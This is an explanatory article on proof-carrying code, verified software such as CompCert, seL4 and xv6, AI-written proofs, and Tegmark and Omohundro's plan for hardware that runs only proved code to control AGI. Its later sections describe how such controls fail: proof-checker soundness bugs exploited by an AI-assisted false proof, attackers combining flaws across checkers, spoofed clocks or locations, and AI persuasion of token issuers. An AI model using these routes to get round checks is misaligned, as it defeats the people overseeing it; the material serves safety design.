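# Proof-carrying code and provably compliant hardware in Tegmark and Omohundro's safety proposal

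## The proposal in outline and the 1996 method behind it

Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a mathematical proof about its behaviour that a computer can check. Necula and Lee (1996) introduced the method in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* so that an operating system could run small programs from untrusted sources without endangering the rest of the machine. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed it in *Provably safe systems* as the basis for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at most mental tasks.

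Under the proposal by Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, AI discovers the algorithms, writes them as a program, and writes the proof that the program meets a specification. People control the specification, though AI may help them complete it. They also control the proof checker, which *Provably safe systems* bars AI from writing. Powerful computers would run only programs that pass the check, and similar locks, which Tegmark and Omohundro call provable contracts, would guard equipment such as drones and DNA synthesisers. The two men expect neural networks to find the algorithms and proofs, but they expect the programs that pass to be ordinary code, because they consider the inner workings of neural networks too messy to verify easily. The plan grew out of a 2013 paper by Omohundro. In an excerpt, *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013),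 he argued for proving safety constraints on autonomous systems, starting from proof checkers short enough for people to inspect.

### Specifications, proofs and checkers

A specification is a statement, in a formal language, of what a system must or must not do. For example, "the program never writes outside these sixteen bytes" can become a specification once someone defines "program", "write" and "byte" in symbols. A formal proof is a derivation in which every step follows a fixed rule, such as the rule that allows the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". A proof checker is a program that goes through the steps in order and accepts the proof only if each step has exactly the form its rule permits and the last line is the statement to be proved. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a program for building proofs, the checker is called the "kernel", which is unrelated to an operating system's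 kernel.

Finding a proof can take far more work than checking one. A proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length allowed, and a search may have to try a great many of them. Checking a proof takes one pass over it. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for MetaMath, a library of formal mathematics, that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

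Because of this gap, the author of a proof need not be trustworthy. A correct checker will reject any derivation with a false step, however clever or hostile its author. The guarantee still depends on the checker being correct, the rules being sound, and the proved statement being the one people wanted. The trusted base is everything like this that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the proof itself does not establish.

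### How the 1996 system works

The kernel of an operating system is the core program that controls the whole machine. Applications sometimes run much faster if they can install a little code inside it, but a fault there can corrupt everything else. Before 1996, a kernel could interpret such code slowly, checking each operation, or insert checks into the code, or accept only the output of a trusted compiler. Necula and Lee wanted the kernel to run machine code at full speed, with no checks while it runs.

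The recipient first publishes a safety policy. The policy contains a precondition (Pre), which states what the kernel guarantees when it calls the program; a set of rules and axioms for proofs; and a generator, a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula. The generator is based on an idealised version of the processor, which omits much of the real one's detail but adds safety checks. Before it reads address *a*, it tests a condition rd(*a*), "safe to read", and before it writes to *a*, it tests wr(*a*), "safe to write". If a test fails, the idealised machine stops. A program is safe if it can never cause a test to fail. The real processor performs no such tests, and does not need them once somebody has proved that they would always succeed.

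The generator works through the machine code backwards, from the last instruction to the first, and collects what must hold before each one:

- a load adds the requirement rd(*a*) for its address, and a store adds wr(*a*);
- a branch produces one requirement for each way the program can go;
- an addition adds nothing, but the generator replaces the register that receives the sum with the sum itself, wherever that register appears in the requirements collected so far.

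The requirement that has accumulated at the first instruction is VC₀ (VC for "verification condition"). The safety predicate, SP, then reads:

SP = for all values of the registers and all contents of memory, Pre ⇒ VC₀

The formula SP means that if the kernel meets its obligations, no test can fail, whatever the state of the machine. The producer of the program has to prove this formula and ship the proof with the code. The recipient computes SP itself from the machine code it received, so it doesn't have to trust the producer to supply the right formula. It then checks that the proof establishes SP, and from then on runs the code without further checks.

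Necula and Lee illustrate this with a kernel table that holds two words for each user process, a tag and a data word. A process may read both of its own words but may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. The kernel calls the user's code with the address of the tag in register r0, and the data word is 8 bytes after the tag. Pre is therefore the condition that r0 contains a valid 64-bit value, that rd(r0) and rd(r0+8) are true, and that wr(r0+8) is true if the word at r0 is not zero. The user's program adds one to the data word if writing is allowed. The generator works upward from the bottom row of the table below, where "mem[*a*]" means the word at address *a*.

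| Instruction | Purpose | What must hold before it runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. r1 := r0 + 8 | address of data | rd(r0+8); rd(r0+8−8); if mem[r0+8−8] ≠ 0 then wr(r0+8) |
| 2. load r0 from r0 + 8 | fetch data | rd(r0+8); rd(r1−8); if mem[r1−8] ≠ 0 then wr(r1) |
| 3. load r2 from r1 − 8 | fetch tag | rd(r1−8); if mem[r1−8] ≠ 0 then wr(r1) |
| 4. r0 := r0 + 1 | add one | if r2 ≠ 0 then wr(r1) |
| 5. if r2 = 0, go to 7 | skip if tag is zero | if r2 ≠ 0 then wr(r1) |
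| 6. store r0 at r1 | write data back | wr(r1) |
| 7. return | finish | nothing |

The top row is VC₀. Each of its three parts follows directly from Pre, since r0+8−8 equals r0. That equation also needs a proof, because 64-bit arithmetic wraps around. It holds only if r0 starts as a valid register value, so Pre includes that condition. A simple theorem prover found the whole proof automatically, and checking it took 1.4 milliseconds. The checker was about five pages of C.

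If the programmer leaves out instruction 5, VC₀ requires wr(r0+8) to hold regardless of the tag's value. Pre implies wr(r0+8) only when the tag is not zero, so there is no valid proof to send.

The same arrangement protects against tampering. If someone alters the code in transit, the recipient will very likely compute a different safety predicate, which the enclosed proof does not match. An altered proof will usually fail the check. The recipient will accept an altered package only if it contains a valid proof for its code, and in that case the code still obeys the policy.

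A digital signature guarantees much less than a proof, because it only establishes where a program came from, and the signer can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one. Necula and Lee conceded that signatures would probably be faster to check and much faster to produce, though they had no complete implementation to measure. Unlike proofs, however, signatures require somebody to manage and distribute keys.

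### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small routines that examine each packet arriving from a network and decide whether to pass it to an application. The policy allowed a filter to read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, to write only to the scratch area, and to branch only forwards, which rules out loops and so guarantees that the filter finishes. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor. Their prover, which they called "admittedly a toy", produced each proof in 5 to 10 seconds when it could do so without help. Otherwise, the programmer had to add another fact about arithmetic to the prover.

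| Filter | Accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| 2 | IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| 3 | IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| 4 | TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

They then ran the filters over a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy university network and compared them with three established ways of making such code safe. The proved filters were about ten times faster than the Berkeley Packet Filter, which interprets each filter and checks it as it runs. They were about 25 per cent faster than code treated with software fault isolation, which inserts checks before memory operations. They were also faster than filters written in the safe part of Modula-3, a language whose compiler prevents stray memory accesses.

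The 25 per cent is the most informative of these results. For the fault-isolation test, Necula and Lee added checks to their own hand-tuned filters, so the difference almost entirely reflects the time added by run-time checks. They even relaxed the rules for fault isolation, letting it read past the end of a packet. The other two comparisons also include the difference in speed between hand-written assembly and interpreted or compiled code.

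Checking the proof makes startup take longer than with any of the alternatives. For filter 4, the proved version made up the lost time after 1,200 packets compared with the Berkeley Packet Filter, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with software fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even the longest of these periods was under half a minute.

### What the authors could not do

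No algorithm can find a proof for every safe program, because the general problem is undecidable. Necula and Lee offered a partial solution, though they did not need it for the packet filters. A producer who cannot prove that an operation is safe can insert a run-time check there and prove the easier theorem that results.

Loops were harder because a prover needs an invariant to reason about them, a statement that remains true on every pass, and finding the right one often takes human insight. Their system could not find invariants, so they wrote the one for a 39-instruction checksum routine themselves. The routine ran twice as fast as the operating system's own C version, and its 1,610-byte package took 3.6 milliseconds to check. They called invariants the main obstacle to automating proofs for general machine code.

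Proofs can also grow exponentially with the length of the program, particularly when it has many conditional branches in a row. This didn't happen in any of their examples, and they suspected this was because they habitually wrote programs that people can understand. An AI that writes code doesn't have this habit unless somebody imposes it. Extra invariants help here too, because they split a long proof into shorter ones.

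Their processor model also left out the cache, timing and interrupts, which they considered irrelevant to packet filters. A proof in this system therefore gives no protection against a program that leaks a secret through its running time.

### Why the method stayed rare

A weak form of the idea did spread. The textbook chapter *Proof-Carrying Code* counts the Java bytecode verifier as one extreme of proof-carrying code, because Java programs carry type declarations that make them easier to check. But those types cannot express a policy like the one for the tag and the data word, and Java has to check array bounds while the program runs.

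The full method puts the hard work on the producer, and few producers could do it. Morrisett (2005), in *Open Problems with Certifying Compilation*, reported that a certifying compiler could translate a program and its proof together. For simple policies such as memory safety, it could generate the proof automatically if the programmer started from a type-safe language. But most of the code that needed to be trustworthy was in C or C++, which are not type-safe, and useful policies had to go well beyond type safety. Developers have since proved much stronger properties of the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler, but only with years of expert labour. Tegmark and Omohundro bet that AI will take over that labour, and by 2023 they could already point to a system from Meta that had proved 82.6 per cent of MetaMath's theorems.

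A proof shows that code is safe only if the recipient computes the right formula, so the generator that produces the formula belongs to the trusted base. The generator did not stay small in practice. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) reported that the one in a commercial system for Java had 23,000 lines of C. A bug anywhere in it could lead both sides to prove and check a formula that does not imply safety, and the proof checker would not detect the error.

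Appel's remedy was to remove the generator. He described the processor's instructions directly in a general-purpose logic, as a relation between the machine's state before and after each step. An instruction that breaks the policy has no next state, so a program is safe if every state it can reach has one. The producer must prove that the program is safe in this sense from the axioms of logic and arithmetic, and must also prove any typing rules the proof uses. The consumer still has to trust the checker, the policy and the description of the processor. That description took about 1,600 lines of logic for a large part of the instruction set of the SPARC, a Sun Microsystems processor.

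Making the trusted base small required a great deal of proof. Appel's group had written some 30,000 lines of it by 2001, before the system was complete. According to *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, Princeton University's history of the project, the work ran from 1999 to 2005 and fed a series of doctoral theses. It ended with a compiler from one language, Standard ML, to one processor, and a machine-checked guarantee of one property, memory safety. The trusted base can be made small, but never as small as the 300 lines of a MetaMath checker, because someone still has to get the processor and the policy right.

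### Linux: a verifier instead of a proof

The problem Necula and Lee addressed in 1996 is now common. Since December 2014 the Linux kernel has let users load small programs into it through a system called eBPF. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) describes how people now use eBPF to build entire components of the kernel. (The letters stand for "extended Berkeley Packet Filter", but its designers chose the name for familiarity and did not base the design on the older filter.) Unlike in Necula and Lee's method, the program arrives without a proof, and a verifier inside the kernel determines whether it is safe. According to the kernel's documentation, *eBPF verifier*, the verifier simulates every instruction along all possible paths and tracks what each register could contain. The kernel then compiles the accepted program to machine code.

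This spares programmers from producing proofs, which probably explains much of its success, but it places a large analysis program in the trusted base. Sun and Su, in *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions*, call the verifier "complicated and error-prone" and note that its bugs continue to cause security problems. The verifier also rejects some safe programs because its analysis is approximate.

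In November 2025, Sun sent the Linux developers *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, a set of patches that bring proofs back for cases where the verifier fails. One of Sun's examples computes a number that can only be 0 or −134, and later tests whether it equals −136. The verifier tracks ranges and individual bits, so it misses that only two values are possible and rejects the program because of an error on a path that can never run. With the patches, the kernel passes the exact condition under which that path would run to a solver outside the kernel. The solver returns a 715-step proof that the condition is impossible, and the kernel checks the steps before continuing.

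The solvers have more than 500,000 lines of code, none of which the kernel has to trust, while the checker has about 5,000. In tests, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected. Proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took up to about three seconds to check. The 403 figure may somewhat overstate how well the method works. Alexei Starovoitov, one of the maintainers of eBPF, pointed out that many of the failures in Sun's collection looked alike. Sun agreed that many had similar causes, since the collection came from compiling the same sources with different settings. The patches also don't shrink the trusted base, because they add the new checker and keep the old verifier.

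Other groups want proofs to cover everything the verifier checks, and they differ mainly in where the invariants come from. In *VEP*, by Wu, Feng and colleagues, the programmer writes annotations. In *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs*, Hamza and Zavalia (2025) infer the certificates automatically, outside the kernel. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026), a talk proposed for the Linux Plumbers Conference in October 2026, describes a kernel that still finds and checks its own proofs, and a prototype from the Technical University of Munich that separates the two tasks. In the prototype, an untrusted program finds the loop invariants and puts them in a certificate. A checker in the kernel then confirms that each invariant holds when the loop begins, still holds after every pass, and justifies each memory access.

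The prototype handles only some eBPF programs, and early results look best on large ones, where the existing verifier has many paths to explore. Fink regards the safety policy as a central design problem. The packet filters of 1996 needed four rules, whereas a policy for eBPF would have to cover every instruction, every kernel function a program may call and every resource the kernel manages, and be updated as these change.

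## What verified kernels and compilers prove, assume and cost

The packet filters of 1996 had at most 47 instructions, and their proofs covered little more than memory safety. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal requires proofs about far larger programs, covering what they do as well as which memory addresses they access. Two projects from 2009, the CompCert compiler and the seL4 operating-system kernel, showed that people could produce such proofs for practical software. They also give a baseline for how much work such proofs take without AI.

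### CompCert

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. A compiler bug can silently turn a correct program into a faulty one, and a proof about the source code then no longer applies to what the machine runs. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes CompCert, a compiler that comes with a proof that it does not introduce such faults. It translates a large subset of C into assembly code for PowerPC, a processor family popular in avionics.

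The theorem compares the behaviour of two programs. A behaviour *B* records a program's input and output, and whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong", which means doing something undefined such as reading past the end of an array. For a source program *S* and its compiled version *C*, CompCert guarantees:

if *S* cannot go wrong, then for every behaviour *B*, *C* ⇓ *B* ⇒ *S* ⇓ *B*

Here "*C* ⇓ *B*" means that *C* can run with behaviour *B*. The compiled program therefore does only what the source program could have done, so any specification of behaviour that developers have proved for the source also holds for the compiled code. The theorem does not cover source programs that can go wrong. It also holds if CompCert rejects a program, and Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would still count as verified.

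CompCert works in 14 passes, each with its own proof. The proof for a pass pairs states of the original program with states of the translated one, and shows that whenever the original takes a step, the translation can take steps that have the same input and output and end in a paired state. In register allocation, for instance, the compiler moves variables into the processor's limited set of registers, and two variables may share a register if the program never needs both at once. The proof therefore requires a variable to keep its value only while the program may still read that value.

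Choosing registers for variables is a hard search problem, and CompCert leaves part of it to unverified code. A simple verified routine then checks the choice and stops the compilation if two variables conflict. Necula and Lee divided the work similarly, between an untrusted prover and a trusted checker.

The whole development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. The compiler accounts for 14 per cent of those lines, definitions of the languages for 10 per cent, and the proof for 76 per cent. On a small set of benchmarks, the compiled programs ran 12 per cent slower than those from GCC, a standard compiler, at its second level of optimisation.

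Leroy wrote that users still had to trust the formal definitions of C and PowerPC assembly, which he considered perhaps the most delicate point. They also had to trust Coq itself, the tools that turned the Coq text into a working compiler, and the unverified parser, assembler and linker.

Outside testers found that CompCert produced wrong code only because of errors in its unproved parts. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) describes three years of work with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The testers reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tried, including CompCert, silently produced wrong code for some valid program. They found no bugs in the middle part of CompCert, although they had found some in that part of every other compiler. By early 2011, a development version of CompCert was the only compiler for which they could find no wrong code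 using Csmith. They had spent about six years of processor time trying, according to a passage quoted in *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019).

Random testing cannot show that no errors remain. CompCert also optimises less than GCC, which leaves fewer places for bugs, but that would hardly explain why the testing found none.

### seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that leaves jobs such as running device drivers to ordinary programs, so that little code has full control of the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its C code refines an abstract specification, which describes the effect of each system call but not how the kernel achieves it. They related the states of the C program to states of the specification. They then proved that whenever the C program moves from one state to another, the specification permits a step between related states.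 The proof went through two stages, with a more detailed specification in between.

If the assumptions hold, the kernel can never crash or enter an infinite loop, and programs running on it can't subvert it with malformed requests, because the proof covers anything user programs do. Klein and colleagues conceded that a cynic could say the C code simply has the same bugs as the specification. They answered that the specification is a third the size of the code and much easier to reason about.

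The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language. The proof covered 7,500 lines of C, by the count of Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel. It left out the assembly and about 1,200 lines of C that start the machine. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware and the management of the processor's caches were correct, and it applied only to a single processor core. The team later removed one of the largest assumptions, that the compiler was correct, by proving that the compiled binary correctly implements the C code. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports this proof and another that the kernel enforces its access controls.

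Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The original proof took about 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. Nine of those person-years went into languages, tools and libraries, and Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for another kernel to take six. Invariants were the main difficulty, as they were for loops in Necula and Lee's system, and took 80 per cent of the effort in the first and larger stage of the proof.

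Testing and early use found 16 defects in the C code before the main verification work began, and verification found another 144. Most of the defects in the C code were slips such as typing errors and misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

A verified kernel also takes a lot of work to change. One new system call, which combined several existing ones, took a day to write and less than a person-week to prove. Another feature altered less than 5 per cent of the code but broke many invariants, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. Developers who revise their software every week could not keep it verified with that much work unless the proof repairs were automated.

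### How this differs from proof-carrying code

In proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof that a recipient who doesn't trust the sender can check. The developers of CompCert and seL4 each made their proof once. Leroy's theorem covers every program that CompCert compiles, so nobody has to prove anything when compiling a new one. But someone who receives a compiled program cannot tell whether CompCert produced it, and must either trust the sender or compile the source again. The theorem also guarantees only that the compiled program matches its source, so if the source deletes the user's files, the compiled program will too.

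Proof-carrying code comes with a proof that the compiled program obeys the recipient's policy, regardless of the source code. Leroy notes that developers could, at least in theory, turn a verified compiler into one that produces a proof with each program. seL4 is a single program, so a recipient could in principle recheck its proof, but that proof doesn't cover the applications running on top. A system built on Tegmark and Omohundro's plan would need both a platform that developers verify once and new programs that come with their own proofs.

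### Proofs written by AI

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro's evidence that AI would make proofs easier to produce included a Meta system that had proved 82.6 per cent of MetaMath theorems. Those were mathematical theorems, and a high percentage is less useful for software, where one unproved lemma can leave a gap in the guarantee. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) lists earlier AI systems for Coq that proved only 12 to 48 per cent of the theorems they attempted.

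Kan and colleagues instead gave whole lemmas to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7. The agent wrote a complete proof by any method it chose, and Coq checked it. If the check failed, the agent used the error message to try again, up to thirty times. Surrounding software blocked shortcuts such as assuming the goal as an axiom or dropping a lemma. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs, where a single lemma can take an expert days to prove. It also proved all 318 lemmas in a library where earlier provers had proved about one in eight.

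This is strong evidence that AI can fill in proofs, but weaker evidence that it can plan them, because people had already chosen and stated the lemmas. The original proofs had also been available for years, so the model may have seen them in training. The agent did prove 72 lemmas that nobody had yet ported to the unfinished Lean version of Iris, though Coq versions already existed.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich of MIT used Claude Code agents to verify the kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like system not designed for verification (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). Their proof is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it does not assume a correct compiler. It does assume that the official formal model of RISC-V, an open processor design, and the researchers' own model of memory and devices are accurate. The proof covers several cores running at once, interrupts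 at any moment, and power cuts, whereas the proof by Klein and colleagues covered only one core with interrupts mostly switched off.

| | CompCert, 2009 | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the proof | compiler from a subset of C to PowerPC assembly | 7,500 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly, in compiled form |
| Lines in the proof assistant | 42,000, including the compiler | 200,000 | 1.6 million |
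| Effort | 3 person-years | about 20 person-years | 102 days |
| Main assumptions | language definitions; parser, assembler and linker; Coq and its tools | compiler, assembly and boot code, caches, hardware | model of the processor, memory and devices; Rocq |

If Kaashoek and Zeldovich both worked on nothing else, 102 days comes to a little over half a person-year, not counting the cost of running the agents. They could build on Iris and the RISC-V model, whereas Klein and colleagues had to create much of their own framework. Even so, the saving in human labour is very large. The proof has about 240 lines for each line of xv6, roughly ten times the ratio for seL4, but its length matters less because Rocq checks it and nobody has to read it.

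The two researchers still laid out the overall plan in detail and were heavily involved in designing the intermediate layers, abstractions and specifications. Their prompts totalled about three times the length of their paper. Tegmark and Omohundro always meant people to control the specification, but they expected AI to take over work such as designing the intermediate layers.

The main theorem implies, for example, that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few specified errors. It also covers files that survive a restart, and unverified programs in a sandbox, which may print anything but cannot corrupt the kernel. It does not guarantee progress. A kernel that froze before printing anything would satisfy the theorem, so the researchers ran xv6 to confirm that it produces output. The theorem also does not rule out information leaks between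 processes, which is a more serious omission for a kernel that has to confine untrusted code.

The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, including some that would crash the kernel, as well as one in the RISC-V model and one in the tool that translates the model into Lean. The bug in the model is the most worrying because the model is part of the trusted base. Work on the proof revealed this bug, but a proof can also succeed when the model is wrong. The proof also doesn't establish that a particular chip matches the model.

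*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which Tegmark also co-wrote, tests how well AI can produce a program and its proof together in three languages built for verification: Dafny, Lean, and Verus, which works with Rust. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, uses it as its main broad benchmark and classes the task as writing code and proofs. Another benchmark, VERINA, also has the model write the specification. The thesis adds Dalek Bench, in which a model completes or repairs proofs inside an existing code repository, a task closer to the maintenance that took the seL4 team so much work.

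### A verified program on an unverified runtime

By early 2026, AI had produced a verified program of some practical importance. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted zlib, a compression library, from C to Lean and proved the result correct. One of the main theorems about the new version, lean-zip, is that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original.

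The April 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a program verified in Lean. The blogger told a Claude agent to look for faults, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn the code was verified and give up. In about 19 hours and 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found that a tiny file with an enormous stated size could crash the unverified archive parser.

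It also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. The runtime could reserve a very small buffer and then write far more data into it. The error affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and developers could not remove it by proving their own code correct. As in the Csmith study, the faults lay outside the proofs.

### When the checker is wrong

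The proposal relies on a proof checker of a few hundred lines. The kernels of Lean and Rocq are larger and support more features. In 2009 Leroy wrote that a fault in the proof assistant was probably the least of his concerns, and Klein and colleagues were similarly confident. But Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that developers have found soundness bugs, which let a checker accept a false statement, in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. Such bugs probably did little harm while the people writing proofs wanted the proofs to be correct.

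On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in Rust.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explained the failure in a postmortem on 1 August, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean's underlying logic was sound, but the kernel that implemented it failed to check one part of certain data-type definitions. nanoda did check that part, but the older version had an unrelated gap, and the disproof exploited both gaps. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported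 the bug on 28 July. The developers had a fix within an hour and released it the same day.

Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the same bug could have let someone "prove" an unsafe program safe. Triggering it required sending the faulty definition directly to the kernel, because Lean's front end catches the definition in ordinary source code. That requirement is reassuring for mathematicians checking their own work, but much less so for someone checking a proof from an AI they do not trust.

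The Collatz bug was one of at least eight soundness bugs reported in Lean in a month, and AI helped to find at least five of them. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe one that Patrick Hulin found with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers fixed it on 22 July, three days before Kumar published the disproof. The Lean notes for 10 August add three more, one of which could also defeat comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs. On 21 August, Lean 4.33.1 fixed another three bugs that allowed a contradiction to be proved, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models.

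One of Selsam's three reports concerned the runtime rather than the kernel. On a machine with enough memory, a counter could overflow and corrupt data, which an attacker could exploit to produce a false proof. The same release required a newer version of GMP, an arithmetic library, because bugs in older versions could make Lean produce incorrect results. A system with a short kernel can therefore still have a large trusted base. MetaMath's 300-line checker needs a Python interpreter, an operating system and a processor, all far larger than the checker.

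The Collatz episode supports Tegmark and Omohundro's preference for simple checkers. Both gaps were in code for features that Lean 4's developers had added to the kernel partly for speed, and a checker without those features cannot have bugs in them. But a simpler checker usually needs longer proofs, as Appel's group found when it shrank the trusted base of proof-carrying code. The xv6 proof is already 1.6 million lines long.

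Using several checkers also helps if they are up to date and differ enough. The current nanoda rejected the Collatz disproof. lean4lean, another checker, had the same bug as Lean because its developers had ported that part of the official kernel. According to the Lean 4.34.0 notes, nanoda accepted a false proof based on one of Selsam's other bugs, which lean4lean is believed not to have. Together, current versions of the two checkers would probably have stopped the Collatz disproof and all three of Selsam's attacks, although neither alone would have stopped them all.

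That record may not carry over to an opponent who knows which checkers the recipient uses. If each of two checkers wrongly accepted one false proof in a thousand, and their errors were independent, only one in a million would pass both. But an attacker chooses which proofs to submit, and can look for a flaw in each checker and combine them, as the Collatz disproof did. Kumar thought it was a coincidence that nanoda's bug had become public shortly before, but could not rule out that the model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested that models had simply become strong enough to find such bugs.

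Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, wants to make independent checking routine. Its plan for September 2026 to February 2027 includes a command that rechecks a proof with every kernel shipped with Lean, including new ones that other developers write independently. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have gone further by porting their entire xv6 development from Rocq to Lean, two proof assistants with separate kernels.

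## Hardware that runs only proved code, and provable contracts

A proof checker protects people who choose to use it. In 1996 that was enough, because the owner of the operating system wanted protection from other people's programs. The owner of a building full of GPUs, the graphics processors that run most large AI models, may want to run a dangerous program and could skip the check. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want to build the check into the hardware.

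### The parts of the architecture

*Provably safe systems* defines four terms:

- A provably compliant system is any system that provably meets a formal specification. It can consist of hardware, software, social institutions or a mixture. Proof-carrying code is one example.
- Provably compliant hardware (PCH) is physical hardware whose operation is under the control of a provable contract.
- A provable contract uses secure hardware to check compliance with a specification before it allows a physical action. It may check formal proofs, digital signatures or zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else.
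- A provable meta-contract constrains how people create or change other provable contracts. It might lay down a voting procedure for updates, or require every contract to obey local law.

Provable contracts are named after smart contracts, blockchain programs that carry out a transaction when certain conditions hold. They would extend this idea from transactions to drones, robots, GPUs and factories.

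The guarantee about code depends on hardware that will not run unproved code. That hardware is only as good as the rules in its contract, and the rules depend on the meta-contract that governs changes to them, since anyone who can rewrite the rules can permit anything. At the highest level, Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a meta-contract that encodes basic human values. Every contract, including that one, is a program on a chip, so the whole structure also depends on the security of the chips.

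### How a compliant GPU would treat a program

Tegmark and Omohundro's definitions, combined with Necula and Lee's method, imply how a compliant GPU would work, although Tegmark and Omohundro do not describe a circuit. A program arrives as machine code, with a formal proof that running it meets the GPU's specification. The contract may also require a signature or a token. The GPU then checks the proof against the code, as Necula and Lee's kernel did.

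If the check succeeds, the program runs. The proof covers every input the specification allows, so it needs to be checked only once. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that the operating system keep a record of which proofs it has checked, so that only the first run takes longer. That record becomes part of the trusted base, because an attacker who can add an entry to it can run code without a proof. The system would also have to discard old entries whenever a meta-contract changed the specification.

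If the check fails, the GPU does not run the program, even if the program is safe and only its proof is faulty.

To guard against tampering, Tegmark and Omohundro want chips to have sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields, and a contract that states when to warn the network and when to erase the chip's cryptographic keys. Without its keys, a captured chip could no longer pass for a trusted one. A laboratory device might also destroy any dangerous chemicals or organisms it holds. They acknowledge that an attacker who cannot take over a machine may still be able to disable it by setting off its sensors.

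Training is hard to fit into this scheme because it requires running neural networks that carry no proof. The GPUs that train them would need a looser specification, perhaps one that permits an unproved network to run inside software that is proved to confine it.

### Physical impossibility in place of punishment

Tegmark and Omohundro compare the limits of compliant hardware to the laws of physics. A program could no more break the chip's rules than an engineer could build a perpetual-motion machine. A provable contract is supposed to make a breach physically impossible, rather than rely on people's fear of the courts as an ordinary contract does. Tegmark and Omohundro also compare their plan to US drug approval, in which a company must satisfy experts at the Food and Drug Administration before it sells a medicine. Society would still agree on the safety standards for AI, but the hardware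 would enforce them automatically.

Comparing a chip's rules to the laws of physics works well for a program, which can do only what the processor lets it do, but less well for a person holding the chip. The laws of physics apply everywhere, whereas a chip's rules apply only while the chip behaves as its designers' model predicts, and a person with tools can change how it behaves. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise this and call for precise models of the hardware and of what an attacker can do to it.

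### Expiry dates, geofences and tokens

Some of the limits they suggest do not require anyone to formalise what a safe program is:

- A program could have an expiry date, after which compliant hardware would refuse to run it.
- A chip could contain rules about where it may operate and a GPS module to measure its location.
- A GPU could need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep working. A regulator might issue tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them among its machines.
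- If the tokens expired quickly, the issuer could shut down every system that depended on them by stopping the supply.

These rules need trustworthy inputs. An owner could defeat an expiry date by turning back the clock, or a geofence by feeding the chip a false position. Tokens are useful because a chip cut off from the token issuer stops by default, but they also give the issuer great power. *Provably safe systems* warns that small groups with too much power become targets for bribery, blackmail and persuasion by AI, so a meta-contract would have to control the issuer too.

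Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories. They note that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was "00000000". They would then move on to the GPUs that run AGI, the factories that make them and the supply chains that serve the factories. Controlling these could also limit how fast the most advanced AI progresses.

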